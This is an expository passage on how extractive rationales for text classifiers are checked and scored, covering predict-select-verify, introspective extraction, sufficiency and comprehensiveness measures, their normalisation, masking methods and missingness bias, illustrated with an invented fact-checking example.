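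A rationale can also pass verification but be trivial. In the long review of a book holder, the word "nice" would probably make a predictor output "positive", but Jacovi and Goldberg note that it would not be useful evidence even under predict-select-verify. They therefore add a way to choose among the rationales that pass, by looking for words that change the predictor's label.

As Jacovi and Goldberg note, an accepted rationale need not be complete. Sentence 3 would have passed verification by itself, but the user isn't told this. The rationale also omits sentence 4, which lowered the full page's probability of "supported" from 0.961 to 0.891. A user who objects that the deck dates from 1962 can't tell from sentence 2 whether the predictor took the deck into account.

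A pass also does not establish that the rationale caused the decision. If sentence 2 is deleted, the predictor's total for the other four is −0.5 + 0 + 1.5 − 1.1 + 0.2 = 0.1, which gives p = 0.525, so the label is still "supported". Sentence 2 is therefore sufficient for the label but not necessary.

The check leaves open whether the highlighted text caused the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg write that the decision is "*not* caused by the highlighted text", which goes a little too far for the Fenwell page, where sentence 2 contributed more than any other sentence. We can see the contributions only because the example is invented. A different predictor might ignore sentence 2 whenever sentence 3 is present, yet still output "supported" when it receives sentence 2 alone, and its re-run would look the same.

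Jacovi and Goldberg call the rationales faithful by construction, in the sense that Jain and colleagues gave the phrase. The rationales faithfully describe the order of events, in which the system made its prediction from the full text, picked a passage and checked it. They don't show how the predictor got from five sentences to "supported" in the first step. Jacovi and Goldberg also conclude that Trojan explanations and dominant selectors are impossible because the selector doesn't influence the label, though it does control what the predictor receives in the re-run.

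The last guarantee is that adding a rationale can't lower accuracy, because the label comes from the full text. This is true relative to the predictor in use, but training that predictor to handle fragments may make it less accurate. Bassan and colleagues trained BERT to label texts and also to give the same label when shown only its own selections. Accuracy fell by 0.89 percent on IMDB and by 0.32 percent on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for natural language inference. An image classifier they trained in a similar way lost 4.7 percent on ImageNet. The losses on text seem small next to those of many select-predict systems.

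### Introspective extraction

Yu and colleagues had already put prediction before selection in 2019. They had noticed that the selector in Lei and colleagues' system has to choose text that justifies a label without receiving the label as input, and they suspected that this was one reason for its errors. Their method, *introspective extraction*, has three steps.

1. A classifier, trained beforehand, labels the full text.
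2. The selector receives the text together with that label and chooses a rationale.
3. A separate predictor receives the rationale alone and gives the final label.

This is an open version of the "predict-select-predict" chain that Jacovi and Goldberg later criticised in its hidden form. The final label comes from the rationale, and the system doesn't compare it with the label from the first step, so a mismatch between the two has no effect.

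The selector and predictor train together, as in Lei and colleagues' system, and can develop a code. Yu and colleagues point out that giving the selector the label makes this problem worse, and their results support this. The table shows results for beer appearance, with rationales of about a tenth of each review. Precision is the share of selected words that human annotators also marked.

| System | Accuracy | Precision |
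|---|---|---|
| Full text | 87.59 | – |
| Lei and colleagues | 82.05 | 86.14 |
| Introspective extraction | 87.10 | 68.37 |
| Introspective extraction with a complement predictor | 86.16 | 85.67 |

When the selector had access to the label, accuracy rose almost to the full-text level, but the rationales got much worse. For one review that described a beer as cloudy, "pretty gross" and like swamp water, the selector picked ". looks", "no" and "no".

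The last row adds a third model, which tries to predict the label from the *complement*, the words that the selector left out. The selector is trained to make the ordinary predictor accurate and this one inaccurate, so that it doesn't leave the real evidence in the complement. The test used reviews cut down to the sentences about appearance. Without the third model in training, a classifier given only the complement was right 85.8 percent of the time, close to the 87.1 percent for the whole text, so the selector had left nearly all the evidence out of the rationale. With the third model, the figure fell to 73.6 percent.

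The complement predictor works during training and across the whole dataset. It doesn't check any individual rationale, so introspective extraction doesn't verify in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. Yu and colleagues do have a condition that they call sufficiency, but it requires the rationale to predict the true label as well as the full text does:

P(Y | rationale) = P(Y | full text)

They note that a worthless rationale can satisfy this condition if its position encodes the label. Predict-select-verify instead tests whether the model that labelled the full text gives the same label to the rationale alone. Running the first-step classifier on ". looks", "no" and "no" would have tested this, and more fairly, since that classifier had not trained alongside the selector.

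### Classify, then extract

Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction*, also classify first, but they use "verify" to mean that a person checks the label. Their system should show users a passage that lets them do this quickly. In their example, a review calls a film "A horror movie that lacks cohesion." The word "horror" helps a classifier predict a bad review, because horror films tend to get lower ratings, but an expert would give only "lacks cohesion" as a reason. Pruthi and colleagues treat evidence as a property of the task, so they can compare it with human annotations, whereas an explanation would have to be specific to the model.

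They split the joint probability of a label y and a set of evidence marks e into two factors, one for each step:

P(y, e | x) = P(y | x) · P(e | x, y)

BERT computes the first factor from the full text. A second component computes the other factor by marking each word as evidence or not, taking the neighbouring word's mark into account. It uses BERT's internal representations and, in one version, the predicted label. Predicting the label first lets the classifier learn from every labelled text, even if only a few have marked evidence, which is harder to collect than labels. The film-review experiment used 25,000 labelled reviews for training and only 1,200 with human marks.

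The extractor's F1 against the human marks was 46.3 with the predicted label as an input and 45.4 without it. Selecting the words with the highest attention weights gave an F1 of 27.7. The classifier's accuracy stayed at about 93 percent. The predicted label didn't help the extractor when the task was to detect propaganda in news articles, and Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to how many of those labels were wrong.

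The classifier never runs on the marked words, so this system doesn't verify either. Suppose the Fenwell predictor relied entirely on the postcard in sentence 3 and did not use sentence 2. An extractor trained on human marks would probably still choose sentence 2, and that choice would raise its F1 score. Re-running the predictor on sentence 2 alone would reveal the mismatch if the predictor defaulted to "refuted".

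The extractor can also mark evidence for a label that the classifier did not predict. Pruthi and colleagues show reviews with one set of marks for "positive" and another for "negative". This helps when a review is mixed or the classifier has low confidence. Under predict-select-verify, a passage can't be the rationale if it leads the predictor to the other label.

### How often the check passes

Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 paper illustrates predict-select-verify with examples but does not evaluate it quantitatively. Its numerical experiments concern select-predict systems. The examples are a handful of AG News stories that BERT labelled wrongly, with the words that pushed it towards the wrong topic. They make the procedure clear, but they don't show how often a short rationale passes verification, or whether seeing one helps people dispute a decision, debug a model or take advice. The published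 code is a deliberately minimal version that considers only unbroken stretches of text.

Bassan and colleagues later built the re-run into the training of a closely related system. Their model outputs a label and a selection together, replaces the unselected words with BERT's mask symbol, and runs again. One term in the training loss rises when the second output departs from the model's first label. On IMDB, 98.05 percent of the selections passed the same-label test, with an average length of 29 percent of the review. On SNLI, 95.88 percent passed at 39 percent of the input. Training did not make every selection pass, and a system with a verify step would reject the few percent that failed.

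The high rates are also partly due to training the model to label and select together. Bassan and colleagues ran a search method called SIS on an ordinary BERT classifier without such training. The SIS selections passed 97.89 percent of the time on IMDB but only 49.29 percent on SNLI, where they were also much shorter, at 13 percent of the input. So with an ordinary predictor on a harder task, the check can reject about half of a reasonable selector's selections.

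A good average result does not show that each rationale is sufficient. *This Reads Like That* (Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2023) classifies film reviews by their similarity to stored examples and afterwards extracts the words that matter most to the similarity. When the model received only those words, its confidence in the predicted label fell by 2.63 percentage points on average. That drop is small, but the label could still have flipped for some reviews. Predict-select-verify accepts or rejects each rationale separately.

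In *Are Compact Rationales Free?*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply the same order to medical images. They start with a trained classifier that takes each microscope slide as a large set of small tiles. They freeze the classifier, train a small selector to rank the tiles, and run the classifier on the top-ranked ones to find how few it needs to give the correct label with 90 percent confidence. When they instead trained the classifier together with the selector, a standard measure of the classifier's performance fell by more than 15 points within two rounds of training.

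Whether the selector helped depended on the classifier. For one, it cut the number of tiles needed by 32 to 56 percent compared with a ranking taken from the classifier itself. Others already needed so few tiles that the selector could hardly reduce the number, and for some its ranking was worse than the classifier's own. Jung and colleagues use "sufficiency" only for the model's output and don't claim that a pathologist could make a diagnosis from the selected tiles.

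## Measuring sufficiency by label, confidence and threshold

On the Fenwell page, sentence 2 alone passes the verify step with a confidence of 0.818, and sentences 2 and 4 together pass with 0.599. The confidence on the full page is 0.891. Comparing only the labels ignores these differences. Other tests of sufficiency take confidence into account, and a rationale can pass one test and fail another.

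### Three tests

Let p(x) be the predictor's confidence in its original label on the full text x, and p(r) its confidence in the same label when it receives only the rationale r.

The verify step uses the *same-label test*. With two labels, p(r) must be above 0.5. With more labels, the original label only needs the highest confidence, which could be 0.4.

The *gap test* requires the sufficiency gap, p(x) − p(r), to be small. ERASER reports the gap as a score and sets no cutoff, so anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer has to choose a tolerance.

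The *threshold test* requires p(r) to reach a fixed value τ, regardless of the confidence on the full text. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, used this test in the search method SIS. They define a decision as an output of at least τ, so the test applies only when the output on the full text reaches τ. For beer reviews with a positive prediction for aroma, they set τ at 0.85.

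The table shows the results of all three tests on the Fenwell predictor, with a tolerance of 0.1 for the gap and a τ of 0.85. The last row uses a page without sentence 2.

| Page | Rationale | p(x) | p(r) | Same label | Gap at most 0.1 | At least 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2 | 0.891 | 0.818 | pass | pass | fail |
| Full | 3 | 0.891 | 0.731 | pass | fail | fail |
| Full | 2 and 3 | 0.891 | 0.953 | pass | pass | pass |
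| Without 2 | 3 and 4 | 0.525 | 0.475 | fail | pass | does not apply |

The last row shows the main weakness of the gap test. The predictor barely favours "supported" on the shortened page, so a fall of 0.05 is enough to reverse its answer. The two sentences should not be shown to a user as evidence for "supported" when they lead the predictor to "refuted". The threshold test can wrongly pass a rationale that leaves the predictor much less certain. If the confidence is 0.99 on the full text and 0.86 on the rationale, the rationale passes at 0.85, although the predictor's implied chance of error has risen from 1 percent to 14 percent.

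For a system that outputs only a label, I think the same-label test has to come first, and the confidence gap adds useful information about the rationales that pass.

Carter and colleagues add a rule that would also improve the other tests. They return no rationale if the predictor's confidence already reaches τ on an input with all its information masked, because the predictor would then make the same decision about a great many texts and nothing in this one is clearly responsible. On an empty page, the Fenwell predictor has a confidence of 0.622 in "refuted", so with a τ of 0.5 the rule would stop the sentence about the river from passing as evidence for that label.

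Another version of the gap test limits how far the confidence can move in either direction. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls a set of features ε-sufficient if the average prediction with those features fixed is within ε of the original. With ε at 0.05, sentences 2 and 3 together fail because they raise the confidence by 0.062. A set is *super sufficient* if the prediction also stays within ε whenever more of the input is added. With ε at 0.1, sentence 2 is ε-sufficient but not super sufficient, because adding sentence 4 lowers the confidence to 0.599.

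### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness in ERASER

DeYoung and colleagues pair the gap with a second score, *comprehensiveness*, which measures what happens when the rationale is taken out of the text. With x∖r for the complement, the two scores are

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖r)

Lower scores are better for the first measure and higher scores for the second. Both measures use the label that the predictor gave the full text, even if it predicts a different label for the shorter text.

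| Rationale | p(r) | Sufficiency gap | p(x∖r) | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.818 | 0.073 | 0.525 | 0.366 |
| 3 | 0.731 | 0.160 | 0.646 | 0.245 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.953 | −0.062 | 0.198 | 0.693 |

The gap for sentences 2 and 3 is negative because the predictor is more confident with those two sentences than with the whole page. The rationale leaves out sentence 4, which counts against the claim. Adding sentence 4 lowers the confidence to 0.870 and raises the gap to 0.021. A negative gap often means that the selector has picked the favourable evidence and omitted the unfavourable evidence.

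Comprehensiveness measures how much the confidence falls when the rationale is removed, which the gap does not show. Deleting sentence 2 leaves the label unchanged, but deleting sentence 3 as well cuts the confidence in "supported" to 0.198 and changes the label. Comprehensiveness can also be negative. If the selector chose sentence 4 as the rationale, removing it would raise the confidence to 0.961, for a score of −0.070. DeYoung and colleagues call such a result counter-intuitive if the rationale was the reason for the prediction.

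On the Fenwell page, the two scores rank rationales of any length in the same order. Each sentence adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, so removing a rationale takes away exactly what it contributes alone. The rankings can differ when the effect of one part of the text depends on another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a small model that has four input features. With its outputs rescaled to probabilities, the model's confidence on the full input is 1. Features 2 and 3 have a gap of 0.65 and a comprehensiveness of 0.75, while features 3 and 4 have a gap of 0.70 and a comprehensiveness of 0.95. The first pair is therefore better on sufficiency and the second on comprehensiveness. With two labels, both pairs would fail the same-label test, because the confidence on each pair alone is below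 0.5.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither score is the correct measure of faithfulness. A rationale can mean that its words are enough for the prediction or that the prediction depends on them. These claims need different tests, and the choice between them must depend on what the explanation is for. Predict-select-verify tests only whether the words are enough.

### The same name for different numbers

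Some papers reverse the sufficiency scale so that higher is better. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, treat negative gaps as zero and subtract the gap from 1, so sentence 2 scores 0.927 instead of ERASER's 0.073. Namazov and colleagues adopted this version for their court cases. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025) also treats high sufficiency as good, and tries a cut-off of 0.2 to remove the least sufficient rationales. The same cut-off would remove the most sufficient rationales if applied to ERASER's scores.

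*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides both scores by the confidence on the full text, which changes the gap for sentence 2 from 0.073 to 0.082. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* measures confidence in the correct label instead of the predicted one, which makes no difference when the prediction is right. If the Fenwell claim were false, the correct label would be "refuted". The predictor's confidence in that label is 0.109 on the full page and 0.182 on sentence 2, so the gap would be −0.073. This would suggest that sentence 2 helps the predictor reach the correct label, but sentence 2 only supports the wrong label slightly less strongly than the full page does.

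### Averaging over rationale lengths

Many selectors give every word an importance score and leave open how many words to keep. DeYoung and colleagues handle this in two ways. One is to keep as many of the top-scoring words as human annotators marked on average in that dataset. The other is to compute the scores at several lengths, using the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens, and average them:

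average comprehensiveness = 1/(|B| + 1) · Σₖ [p(x) − p(x∖rₖ)], for k from 0 to |B|

Here |B| is the number of length groups, which is five, and rₖ contains the tokens up to group k. The average for sufficiency has the same form, with p(rₖ) in place of p(x∖rₖ). The result is called the *area over the perturbation curve*, or AOPC.

The average evaluates a ranking of words, so it gives little information about whether any one rationale is sufficient. Positive and negative gaps can also cancel out. If a selector ranks sentence 2 first and sentence 3 second, the gap is 0.073 for sentence 2 alone and −0.062 for both sentences. These average to 0.006, which is close to zero even though the confidence changed noticeably at both lengths.

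DeYoung and colleagues also ranked the words at random for comparison. All the rankings for a dataset use the same predictor. LIME scores words by fitting a simple model to the predictor's outputs on altered copies of the text. The table gives the average gap followed by the average comprehensiveness.

| Ranking | Movies | FEVER | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.097 / 0.129 | 0.122 / 0.037 | 0.052 / 0.036 |
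| Gradients | 0.112 / 0.142 | 0.136 / 0.059 | 0.064 / 0.077 |
| LIME | 0.093 / 0.187 | 0.014 / 0.212 | −0.079 / 0.213 |
| Random | 0.330 / 0.058 | 0.122 / 0.034 | 0.081 / 0.029 |

A raw gap means little unless we know how far the predictor's confidence could have fallen on the text. On FEVER, attention weights have a gap of 0.122, but random words do equally well. On MultiRC, random words have a smaller gap than the best ranking has on Movies.

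### Normalising by the empty input

Carton and colleagues use the predictor's output on an empty input, ∅, as a baseline. They call the fall in confidence from the full text to the empty input the *null difference*:

null difference = max(0, p(x) − p(∅))

Their sufficiency score, before normalisation, is Suff(r) = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(r)). The normalised scores are

NormSuff(r) = (Suff(r) − Suff(∅)) / (1 − Suff(∅))

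NormComp(r) = max(0, p(x) − p(x∖r)) / null difference

They limit both scores to between 0 and 1. When the gap is positive, NormSuff is 1 minus the ratio of the gap to the null difference. It is 0 for a rationale that does no better than an empty input and 1 for a rationale that fully preserves the classifier's confidence.

The Fenwell predictor's confidence in "supported" is 0.378 on an empty page, so the null difference is 0.891 − 0.378 = 0.513. For sentence 2, NormSuff is 1 − 0.073/0.513 = 0.857, and for sentence 3 it is 0.689. The two sentences together score 1, because the formula treats their negative gap as zero. NormComp is 0.713 for sentence 2. For the pair, the division gives 1.35, which the cut-off reduces to 1. The quotient exceeds 1 because the predictor is more confident in "refuted" on the rest of the page than on an empty page.

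A second predictor has the same confidence on the full page and on sentence 2, but its confidence in "supported" on an empty page is 0.800. The raw gap is still 0.073, but the null difference is only 0.091, so NormSuff falls to about 0.2. Sentence 2 has little effect on this predictor, which would answer "supported" even on an empty page. If a predictor is at least as confident on the empty page as on the full one, the null difference is zero and the formulas give no value.

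### How human rationales score

Carton and colleagues applied these measures to human rationales in six datasets, including FEVER, MultiRC and Movies. They used four kinds of predictor, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. Human rationales often scored poorly. In five of the six datasets they were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, even though RoBERTa was the most accurate predictor overall.

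Some of the low scores reflect faults in the annotation. For a claim about the release date of the album *No Way Out*, the annotators' rationale left out the album's title, and its sufficiency was 0.005 on a scale where 1 is best. In a comment containing two personal attacks, an annotator marked only one. The marked attack was fully sufficient, but its comprehensiveness was 0.001 because the other attack remained after it was removed.

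Other scores reflect the predictor's default behaviour. One dataset contains Wikipedia comments in which annotators marked personal attacks. A harmless comment has nothing to mark, so its rationale is usually empty or very short. RoBERTa outputs "no attack" on an empty input, and the rationale for one harmless comment had a sufficiency of 0.971. After normalisation, the rationales for harmless comments scored barely better than an empty input. In FEVER, removing the rationale had seemed to matter more for "refuted" than for "supported", but normalisation largely removed that difference. Similar differences between labels remained in Movies and MultiRC.

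RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but its normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness kept changing. The same rationale can therefore score differently under two versions of the same predictor that are about equally accurate.

Confidence is also an unreliable guide to accuracy. On MultiRC, human rationales had an average sufficiency of 0.85, and RoBERTa was more accurate with the rationales than with the full texts. On short film-review snippets, sufficiency was almost the same, but accuracy fell.

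Namazov and colleagues report a larger disagreement. When they ranked words by attention weights, normalised sufficiency was 0.26, against 0.25 for random words. Yet the classifier's F1 on those rationales was 0.73, the best of any method and close to the 0.77 it reached on full cases. The method with the best normalised sufficiency, 0.61, had an F1 of only 0.58. That method searches for text that preserves the predicted label, and its objective rewards both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so its high scores on these measures are expected. The attention-based rationales evidently lowered the classifier's confidence a great deal without moving many of its predictions to the wrong side of the decision threshold.

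### Fidelity curves

A rationale can score well on both measures because it contains most of the text. To detect this padding, Carton and colleagues remove words from the rationale at random, in steps of 5 percent, from none to all of them. They average the normalised scores over several random trials at each step and plot the results as *fidelity curves*. How quickly each curve falls indicates what kinds of words the rationale contains.

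| The rationale's words are mostly | Sufficiency falls | Comprehensiveness falls |
|---|---|---|
| Informative, with no padding | fast | fast |
| Redundant, repeating the same evidence | slowly | fast |
| Irrelevant | slowly | slowly |
| Dependent on one another | fast | slowly |

When words are redundant, a rationale can lose some of them and still be sufficient. But each lost word goes back into the complement, where it is enough to support the label, so comprehensiveness drops. For example, removing one sentence of the Fenwell pair at random lowers normalised sufficiency from 1 to 0.773 on average, and normalised comprehensiveness from 1 to 0.595.

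By this method, human rationales in Movies and the two other single-text datasets are largely redundant, as one would expect of reviews that repeat their verdict. In MultiRC, the words in a rationale depend on one another, which fits a dataset whose questions take several sentences to answer. For FEVER, both curves fall fast, which indicates a concise rationale under Carton and colleagues' own scheme, although they interpret it as irrelevance.

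### Why an empty baseline is not enough

The empty input corrects for a predictor's default answer. It doesn't correct for how many words the predictor uses, as Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show with two simple models. Each adds up four features that are either 0 or 1:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

When all four features are 1, both models output 1. The weights are the true importance of each feature, so ranking the features by weight explains either model perfectly. Edin and colleagues remove the features one at a time and average the drops from the original output. They start with the most important feature for comprehensiveness and the least important for sufficiency. The perfect ranking gets a comprehensiveness of 0.75 and a sufficiency of 0.50 for f₁, but 0.90 and 0.35 for f₂. The explanation of f₂ looks more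 faithful only because f₂ depends mainly on one feature. Both models output 0 on an empty input, so the null difference is 1 for each and dividing by it would not change the scores.

Edin and colleagues instead find the lowest and highest averages that any ranking could achieve for that model and that text, and place the actual score between them:

normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

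The perfect rankings of f₁ and f₂ then both get 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency, the best possible values.

The limits vary widely in real models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp, so a score of 0.25 is nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Across twelve models, normalisation often changed which model seemed to have the most faithful explanations. When models were ranked by sufficiency, the rank correlation between raw and normalised scores was 0.47 on longer Yelp reviews, 0.72 on IMDB and 1.0 on SNLI, where 1 means an identical order. For comprehensiveness on AG News, it was 0.25. When Edin and colleagues compared explanation methods within a single model, all the correlations were above 0.8, so raw scores are usually good enough for choosing a selector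 for a given predictor. But they found eleven studies from leading venues that compared raw scores across models, and they suggest that those conclusions may need re-evaluation.

Finding the limits takes a lot of computing because a text of N words has N! possible rankings. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use a search that keeps only the most promising partial rankings at each step. When the search kept five, a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes, but for models trained on AG News it had to keep a thousand.

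### Interference from the surrounding text

The gap is the confidence on the full text minus the confidence on the rationale, so it can change even when the rationale and the predictor's response to it stay the same. The Fenwell predictor's confidence on the rationale, sentences 2 and 3, is 0.953. The gap is −0.062 on the full page, but it would be 0.008 if the page had never contained sentence 4, which is outside the rationale.

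In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (November 2025), Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens tested whether a small gap identifies rationales that a model can learn from. They used human rationales from six datasets, split into 14 task versions, and trained four language models of 110 to 160 million parameters on each. If a small gap means that a rationale is informative, a model should more easily learn which words belong to rationales with small gaps, and a classifier should improve when its training pushes its attention weights towards those rationales.

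The results gave little support to either expectation. The gap was unrelated to how well models learned to find the rationale words. Training on the rationales raised average F1 in only 6 to 8 of the 14 task versions, depending on the model. BERT gained most on recognising arguments about unfamiliar topics, where F1 rose from 0.69 to about 0.79. BERT also tended to gain more on datasets with smaller gaps (a correlation of −0.49), but with only six datasets this could easily be chance.

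For individual texts, the results often went the other way. Kamp and colleagues compared the 10% of texts with the largest gaps to the 10% with the smallest, using the task where each model had gained most from rationales. After training with rationales, BERT was right 62 percentage points more often on the texts with the largest gaps, and GPT-Neo 75 points more often. The differences were only 9 points for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT. They conclude that the gap is a poor measure of how informative a rationale is in absolute terms. At its extremes, it reflects how the surrounding text interferes with the rationale, so they rename it *contextual impact*.

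Part of this pattern follows from how they measure the gap, which is on the correct label. A large gap requires high confidence in the correct label on the full text, and this usually means the prediction is right. With two labels, a gap above 0.5 guarantees a correct prediction and a gap below −0.5 guarantees a wrong one, as their plot for BERT shows. The correlation with correct predictions is therefore weak evidence of interference. The formula is better evidence, since any change in the surrounding text that alters p(x) also alters the gap.

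Rationale length also affects the gap. Kamp and colleagues used a dataset of hateful and offensive posts in which several annotators had marked each text. They built one set of rationales from every word any annotator had marked, and another from only the words all of them had marked. The larger selections had smaller gaps for all four models, and training on them mostly worked better. They take this as a sign that the disputed words carry useful information. They may be right, but a larger selection also leaves less text outside it to affect the prediction, so gaps can be compared fairly only between rationales of similar length.

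## What the model sees in place of the unselected text

On the Fenwell page, a missing sentence adds nothing. But BERT processes words in numbered positions, so whoever runs the check has to decide what to do with the positions outside the rationale. They can close the gap, put a symbol in it, stop BERT from reading it, or fill it with other words. Each choice gives BERT a different input, so the same rationale can pass with one and fail with another.

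### Five ways to take words out

The example here is again "the romance was enchanting", with "romance" and "enchanting" as the rationale. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares five ways of handling the other two words. In the table, ▢ stands for the mask symbol, which marks hidden words in BERT's initial training.

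| Method | What the predictor receives |
|---|---|
| Deletion | romance enchanting |
| Mask symbol | ▢ romance ▢ enchanting |
| Attention masking | all four words, with "the" and "was" blocked |
| Zero vector | four positions, with only zeros in the first and third |
| Plausible text | "the romance is enchanting", "a romance so enchanting", "no romance was enchanting" and so on, with the outputs averaged |

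Deletion moves "enchanting" from fourth position to second, right after "romance". Mask symbols keep the selected words in their original positions, but they also give the predictor information about how many words are missing and where.

Attention masking sets the attention weights on the unselected words to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1. The zero-vector method acts earlier in the network, when the model converts each word to a list of numbers, and replaces the list for each unselected word with zeros.

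For plausible text, a language model proposes words for the gaps, and the predictor runs on each completed text x̃. Its confidence in a label y is then an average, weighted by how likely each completion is given the rationale r:

p(y | r) = Σ p(y | x̃) · p(x̃ | r)

Suppose the three completions in the table have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the predictor's confidence in "positive" is 0.95, 0.90 and 0.15. The weighted average is 0.775. All three inputs are readable, but the third contains a "no" that is not in the review. Hase and colleagues sampled ten completions per text, which made this method more than ten times slower than the others.

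Hase and colleagues never replaced the claim in FEVER or the question in MultiRC, so a model run on "the rationale alone" in these tasks also receives the claim or question.

### The out-of-distribution argument

An *out-of-distribution* input is unlike those the model was trained on. Reduced inputs are usually out-of-distribution because ordinary training uses complete texts. Many researchers have worried about this. The most concrete concern, which Hase and colleagues credit to Sara Hooker and colleagues, is that when accuracy falls after words are removed, nobody can tell whether the lost information or the unfamiliar input caused the drop.

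Hase and colleagues object to this version. They argue that when replacing words changes a particular trained model's prediction, there is no ambiguity to resolve. A model trained on reduced inputs might have responded differently, but it would be a different model, and we would learn nothing about this one from its responses. This looks like a good defence of the verify step too, since outputting "supported" for sentence 2 and a row of mask symbols is the predictor's actual behaviour on that input.

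Their answer turns on what people take an explanation to mean.

1. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model has learned to treat as evidence for or against a label.
2. A model learns how to respond to inputs like those in its training data. The data contain no reduced inputs, so they don't settle its response to one.
3. Other things then have a large say in the response. They include the random starting weights, the order of the training examples, the developer's settings, and the model's *prior*, meaning its leanings before it learned the task.
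4. The explanation therefore partly reflects factors that people don't expect it to reflect.

Hase and colleagues call such explanations *socially misaligned*, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg. The same argument applies to scores such as the sufficiency gap, which use the same reduced inputs.

One example is a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. A word's importance is the change in the model's output when the mask symbol replaces the word. Every word's importance therefore depends on the model's output for a lone mask symbol, which never occurred in the training data. Suppose two training runs differ only in their random seed. Both models give "enchanting" a 0.95 chance of being positive, but one gives the lone mask symbol 0.30 and the other 0.60. The word's importance is then 0.65 in the first model and 0.35 in the second, although both learned the same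 thing about it.

The objection and the answer concern different claims. "This predictor outputs 'supported' for this reduced input" is true whatever the reason for the output. "Sentence 2 gave the predictor enough evidence" also requires the predictor to treat the rest of the page as missing, which the re-run alone can't establish. The third premise is also a matter of degree. BERT's initial training included mask symbols, so its response to them is not arbitrary. However, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) points out that such training usually hides only 12 or 15 percent of the words. A rationale of one sentence in five leaves far more of the text hidden. The paper also points out that a model may well lose what it learned about the symbol when it later trains on complete texts.

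### Comparing the methods

Hase and colleagues tested which reduced inputs are least like a model's training data. They trained BERT and RoBERTa ten times each on SNLI and on SST-2, a set of short film-review texts. They then removed a random 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens and measured how often the models still gave the correct label.

Attention masking and the mask symbol did best. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 points for BERT and up to 5.5 points for RoBERTa. With BERT on SST-2, accuracy was up to 10.5 points lower with zero vectors than with mask symbols. Plausible text was regularly more than 10 points behind the best method, which is surprising because it is the only method that produces readable inputs. Part of this gap may arise because Hase and colleagues took a majority vote over ten random selections per text for the other four methods,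 but used only one for plausible text because it was so slow.

In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) report results on deletion that contradict these. They ran an ordinary BERT classifier on human rationales from MultiRC, FEVER and E-SNLI, a version of SNLI with marked words. Replacing the unselected text with mask symbols lowered accuracy on all three datasets. Deleting it raised accuracy on MultiRC from 68 to 74 percent, left it about the same on FEVER and lowered it on E-SNLI. Rationales in MultiRC and FEVER are whole sentences, so deletion leaves ordinary prose, whereas deleting random tokens leaves scattered words. This could explain the disagreement for those two datasets but not for E-SNLI, where annotators marked individual words.

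Kamp and colleagues compared deleting the unselected text with masking it on four models and found similar sufficiency scores. Two of the models, Pythia and GPT-Neo, have no mask symbol, so Kamp and colleagues used a random vector instead. No method is best for every predictor and every kind of rationale, so readers can learn little from a sufficiency score unless they know which method was used.

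### A lean towards one label

Strange inputs harm the check more if they push the predictor towards a particular label than if they only make it less accurate at random. Random errors would mostly make the check reject some good rationales, whereas a push towards one label lets rationales for that label pass too easily and makes rationales for the others fail. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows this with a classifier of brain scans. The classifier correctly outputs "tumor" for a full scan, but blacking out irrelevant regions changed its output to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

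This tendency is known as *missingness bias*. Sridhar and colleagues measure it by comparing how often the model outputs each label on reduced and on full inputs:

bias = D_KL(label frequencies on reduced inputs ‖ label frequencies on full inputs)

The bias is zero if the classifier assigns each label as often to reduced reviews as to full ones. If it labels half of all full reviews positive but only 20 percent of the reduced ones, the bias is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.193.

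To see how this affects the check, suppose each sentence replaced with mask symbols adds −0.3 to the Fenwell predictor's total instead of 0. A one-sentence rationale leaves four sentences masked, which together add −1.2.

| Input | z before | z with the lean | Confidence in "supported" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.574 | supported |
| Sentence 3 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.450 | refuted |
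| No sentences | −0.5 | −2.0 | 0.119 | refuted |

Sentence 3 used to pass and now fails, although neither the sentence nor the predictor's response to it has changed. If the predictor labels some other page "refuted", almost any sentence from that page will pass.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the lean without retraining the model. They compute Wz + b, where z is the list of the model's raw scores, one for each label, and choose W and b so that the result on a randomly reduced input matches the model's label for the full input. On the Fenwell page, adding 1.2 would be enough for a one-sentence rationale and 0.9 for a two-sentence rationale, which is why a separate correction for each proportion of missing text works better than a single one.

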